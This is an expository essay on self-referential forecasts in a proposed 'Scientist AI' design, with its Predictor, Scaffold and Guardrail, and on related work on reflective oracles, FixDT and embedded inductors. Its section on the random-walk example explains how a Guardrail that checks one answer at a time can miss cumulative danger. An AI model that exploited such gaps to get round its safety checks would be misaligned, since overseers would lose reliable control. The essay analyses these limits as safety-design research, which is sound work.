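If the Scientist AI's world model includes its own published answers, the list of things to model seems to grow without end. Suppose someone asks whether there will be a run on a bank. The published answer is an event in the world, so the model needs a variable for it. Someone else can then ask whether that answer will be above 0.5, and the answer to this question needs a variable too. Bengio and colleagues call this a knot, because listing the questions requires already having the variables, and vice versa.

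### Building the language in levels

Their Definition 3.2 builds both lists together, one level at a time. The bottom level contains ordinary statements about the world, including records of what people said. Each later level takes every question that the language can already express and adds statements giving the binary digits of the published answer. If the first digit is 1, for example, the answer is at least 0.5. These new statements make new questions possible, which get their own answers a level higher. For the bank, the levels begin like this:

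1. There will be a run on the bank this week.
2. The published answer to "There will be a run on the bank this week" is at least 0.5.
3. The published answer to the question in line 2 is at least 0.5, with line 2 quoted in full.

Each statement contains the whole text of the one before, so each is longer than the last. A question that quoted its own answer would have to contain a text longer than itself, which is impossible. The Predictor also accepts only questions up to a fixed length, so it has to answer only a limited number of levels of questions.

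The question behind the response function fits this scheme once the designers add do() to the language. For example, the question "How probable is a run if the Scaffold publishes 0.3 as its answer to 'Will there be a run?'" refers to the answer to a different, shorter question.

### How ordinary language brings the circle back

Now consider the statement "The next answer this system publishes will be below 0.5". It quotes nothing, and it will be plainly true or false once the system has published something. Bengio and colleagues require bottom-level statements to describe a determinate property of the world, but they don't exclude statements about the system. If the next published answer is the answer to this very question, the response function is

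f(q) = 1 if q < 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Any answer below 0.5 makes the statement certainly true, and any other answer makes it false. Whether the statement refers to itself depends on what other users ask first, so nobody could catch the problem by checking the wording.

A stubborn reader can produce the same function without any odd wording. Suppose a woman asks whether she will wear a hat tomorrow, and has decided to wear one only if the published probability is below 0.5. Her question is only about a hat, and the circularity arises because she reads the answer, so no restriction on the language would exclude the question.

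Neither case makes the Bayesian posterior inconsistent. If the Scaffold publishes 0.3, she wears the hat, and if it publishes 0.7, she doesn't, so the Predictor has a correct answer to both do() questions. A contradiction would arise only if the posterior had to meet the consistency constraint, which the designers apply only to the published number. For this reader, the Scaffold can never get the residual below 0.5. So separating Q from Q̃ prevents the paradox, while the levels ensure that the list of variables is well defined.

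That separation doesn't help with statements about the posterior itself, which the language also contains. Bengio and colleagues treat a statement such as "the posterior probability of a run is below 0.2" as a mathematical claim with a definite answer. With enough computing power, the Predictor should get such claims right, except when the probability exactly equals the threshold. But it can't get "The posterior probability of this statement is below 0.5" right. If the probability is below 0.5, the statement is true and should get a probability of 1, and if it is above 0.5, the statement is false and should get 0. This happens even if nobody publishes anything, so do() doesn't help.

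The levels prevent a statement from quoting itself, but the language includes mathematics and code, and code can refer to its own text without quoting it. The posterior would still assign a self-referential statement a probability, but it couldn't be right about every such statement, so the designers' accuracy claim needs an exception. I doubt the exception matters for forecasts of floods or bank runs.

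### What do() leaves open

In the definition that the Guardrail uses, the intervention do() sets the answer to a single question "while leaving the deployment rule for all other queries unchanged". The Predictor therefore needs expectations about the system's other answers.

Suppose the Scaffold publishes a forecast for the nervous bank on Monday, a newspaper requests another on Wednesday, and depositors act on the latest number. The Guardrail queries the Predictor for the probability of a run under an intervention that sets Monday's forecast to 0.05. The result depends on how the Predictor models Wednesday's forecast. If its model includes the fact that the Scaffold always publishes the safest fixed point, it predicts another 0.05 on Wednesday and puts the probability of a run at 0.05. If it treats every number from 0 to 1 as equally likely on Wednesday, it puts the probability at 0.50.

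The paper's definition of a dangerous Predictor avoids this difficulty by using do() to set all the answers at once to whatever the guarded system would publish. The Guardrail can't avoid it as easily, because it has to judge single answers as they come up. The designers could give the Predictor the Scaffold's code, which people can read anyway. But the Scaffold chooses its answers by calling the Predictor, so predicting Wednesday's answer means predicting what the Predictor will compute on Wednesday. That may be manageable when later answers don't depend on earlier ones. It becomes circular when two answers depend on each other, as they would for two banks whose depositors watch each other's forecasts.

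### A unique answer that doesn't survive publication

Without a do(), the Predictor also has to average over the answer to the question it is working on. For the town, a uniform prior puts half its weight on answers of 0.5 or more, which get the dike reinforced, so the plain answer is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45

This is the only correct posterior for that prior, but publishing it leaves the risk at 0.80.

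Other priors don't fix this. If w is the prior probability that the published answer is 0.5 or more, the Predictor's plain answer is 0.80 − 0.70w.

| Weight w on answers of 0.5 or more | Plain answer | Risk of damage if the Scaffold publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (uniform prior) | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The plain answer is wrong in every row. If the Scaffold publishes it, the prior over the system's behaviour can't be correct either, because a prior that puts all its probability on a high answer leads the Predictor to compute a low one, and vice versa.

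The posterior's uniqueness therefore doesn't guarantee that the number will still be correct after people read it, or that a different reasonable prior would give the same number.

### Why the symmetry needs an ignorant prior

The prior over published answers also matters for the safety argument. In Example 5.6, forecasts could drive a number up to 100. A mirror symmetry stops the Predictor from favouring 100 over −100, but this symmetry depends on a uniform prior over the published forecasts, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

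A Predictor with that prior has no information about its own future answers. Suppose the Scaffold has a bad rule and publishes a ¾ chance of moving up at every step below 100. The number will then reach 100 within 200 steps about half the time. But unless a do() sets the published forecasts, the Predictor expects them to be high as often as low, so it predicts an ordinary random walk and puts that chance at less than one in a trillion. Seeing fifty forecasts of ¾ in a row wouldn't change its prediction of the next one, because forecasts are independent under a uniform prior.

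If reaching 100 were the harmful event, a Guardrail that checked one answer at a time would miss nearly all of the danger. A better-informed prior would let the Predictor anticipate that event, but would also break the mirror symmetry. The designers could instead keep the uniform prior and have the Guardrail use do() to set a long series of answers, but that would bring back the problem of predicting what the Scaffold will publish.

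### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Other researchers have tried to build predictors whose beliefs about themselves are correct. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an idealised device, O, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult O. Given a program M and a number p, it reports whether M returns 1 with a probability above p:

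- If the probability is above p, O returns 1.
- If the probability is below p, O returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may return either, at random.

The random answers resolve the paradox. Take a program that queries O on whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then returns the opposite of O's answer. If O always gave the same answer, the program would always return the opposite, and O would be wrong. But if O returns 1 half the time, so does the program. The probability is then exactly 0.5, and either answer is allowed. Bengio and colleagues exempt the same borderline case from their accuracy claim. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for every program that is practically certain to stop and return 0 or 1.

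The town can have a consistent forecast on these terms. Suppose the council asks the oracle whether the risk of damage is above 0.5, instead of reading a number, and reinforces the dike if the oracle returns 1. The oracle is consistent only if it returns 1 with probability 3/7. The risk is then 4/7 × 0.80 + 3/7 × 0.10, or exactly 0.5.

However, this requires the council to give up its sharp threshold and let the oracle toss a coin for it. Each consultation gets a fresh random answer, so a house-buyer who consulted the oracle wouldn't learn what the council had heard. The Scaffold, by contrast, publishes one number that everybody can read, and the woman with the hat can compare it with 0.5 herself. The town would also be better off with a plain warning, which cuts the risk to 0.10.

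Consistency also doesn't determine which outcome happens. Suppose every depositor at a bank withdraws exactly when a shared oracle answers that a run is more likely than not. An oracle that always returns 1 (yes) is right, and so is one that always returns 0 (no), or one that returns each half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of a game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, matches some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach.

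### FixDT, where predicting becomes acting

Abram Demski and several colleagues developed fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, for agents whose beliefs influence the world. The agent starts with a function b, which takes a complete set of probabilities p and returns the probabilities that would result if the agent believed p. The response function is a version of b for a single question. The agent must adopt probabilities that satisfy b(p) = p, and if more than one set does, it picks the set with the best expected outcome.

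FixDT requires b to be continuous so that a fixed point is guaranteed to exist. For the hat-wearer, this would mean replacing her sudden switch at 0.5 with a very steep slope, on the grounds that an agent's knowledge of itself has limited precision. Her beliefs would then be consistent, but they would be wrong because she still switches suddenly at 0.5.

FixDT treats actions as beliefs that come true. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot believes it will, the robot can move by adopting that belief. A predictor that chooses among its own fixed points is therefore fully an agent. The Scientist AI's design divides this work between the Predictor, which estimates b, and the Scaffold, which chooses p by a written rule.

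Demski's main worry is that an agent might never learn the true b. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the nervous bank. One is the true response function, with fixed points at 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. The other is false, and maps any forecast to the point halfway between it and 0.95. The average of the two has only one fixed point, 0.95, so the learner publishes that. A run then has probability 0.95, as both hypotheses predicted. Repeating this forecast would give no evidence against the false hypothesis, so the learner never finds out that it could have published 0.05. Demski presents this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof that learning must fail. The Scientist AI has some protection if its records include other people's forecasts for similar banks, some of them reassuring.

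### Predictors with themselves among their hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) centres on learning. Bengio and colleagues cite it on the difficulty of modelling a predictor that is part of its world. The agents in the paper hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. They predict their own next actions in the same way they predict what they will observe.

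An agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its prior gives positive probability to the universe it is in, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. If one agent adds the other's strategy to its list of hypotheses, its own best strategy may change to one that is missing from the other agent's list. If the other agent then adds that strategy, its own best strategy can change too.

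Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor. Its hypotheses include programs that query the inductor itself. Unlike with reflective oracles, all agents that use it must share the same prior, and they can query it only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan. Neither the inductor nor a reflective oracle can be run exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes strategies, built on reflective oracles, that a program could approach through successive guesses, though there might never be a way to tell how close a guess was.

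Meulemans and colleagues also differ from Bengio's group in having their agents condition on their own actions as evidence instead of treating them as interventions. One reason is that today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. The other is that an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two identical AIs can cooperate in this situation because each takes its own cooperation as a sign that its copy will cooperate too.

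Something similar could happen with forecasts. Suppose depositors at the nervous bank act on the average of two published numbers, one from the Scientist AI and one from a rival trained on nearly the same records. The Predictor's only information about the rival's number is that it will match its own. If the Predictor conditions on publishing 0.05, it predicts that the rival will too and puts the probability of a run at 0.05. If it uses do() instead, its own number carries no information about the rival's, and the estimate under a uniform prior is 0.21.

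Conditioning gives the better estimate here only if 0.05 is the number the system will arrive at. The Scaffold also tries numbers such as 0.95 to see what effect publishing them would have, and trying 0.95 doesn't cause the rival to publish it too. So do() is right for trial values, and the Predictor should learn about the rival from the rival's training and track record.

Conditioning can also leave probabilities undefined, a problem that do() avoids. Meulemans and colleagues prevent this by requiring the agent to give positive probability to every possible history, including those with actions it would never take.

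### How much each option has to know about itself

| Option | Variables for its own answers | What it must expect about its other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as interventions | One set for each question | Whatever the Scaffold will publish |
| Only this answer goes unread | One set for each question | Whatever the Scaffold will publish |
| All its future answers go unread | One setting, "no prediction" | Nothing |
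| Answers left out | None | Nothing explicit |

Treating answers as interventions needs a lot of self-modelling, but less than the oracles and inductors provide. The Predictor's expectations about its later answers don't have to match what the Scaffold will publish, so the designers don't need an overall fixed point to define its target. But they have to accept errors like the 0.50 for Monday's forecast, or reduce them by teaching the Predictor how the Scaffold behaves.

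The simplest way to get a well-defined number is to suppose that all future answers go unread. The intervention makes every answer blank, so the number doesn't depend on the prior over answers. The town's risk is 0.80 whatever the designers believe about the system, and the woman wears a hat or not as she usually would. But the Guardrail still needs the intervention option's self-model to check whether showing people the number is safe.

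Leaving the answers out may not prevent the system from modeling them. To leave them out fully, the designers would have to remove statements such as "the next answer this system publishes" from the bottom level of the language, and a capable learner might still reconstruct the missing variable from its records. Even if it doesn't, the mix of warned and unwarned seasons in those records acts as an unchosen prior over the system's answers. If the records contain equal numbers of each, the town's forecast is 0.45, the same as under the uniform prior.
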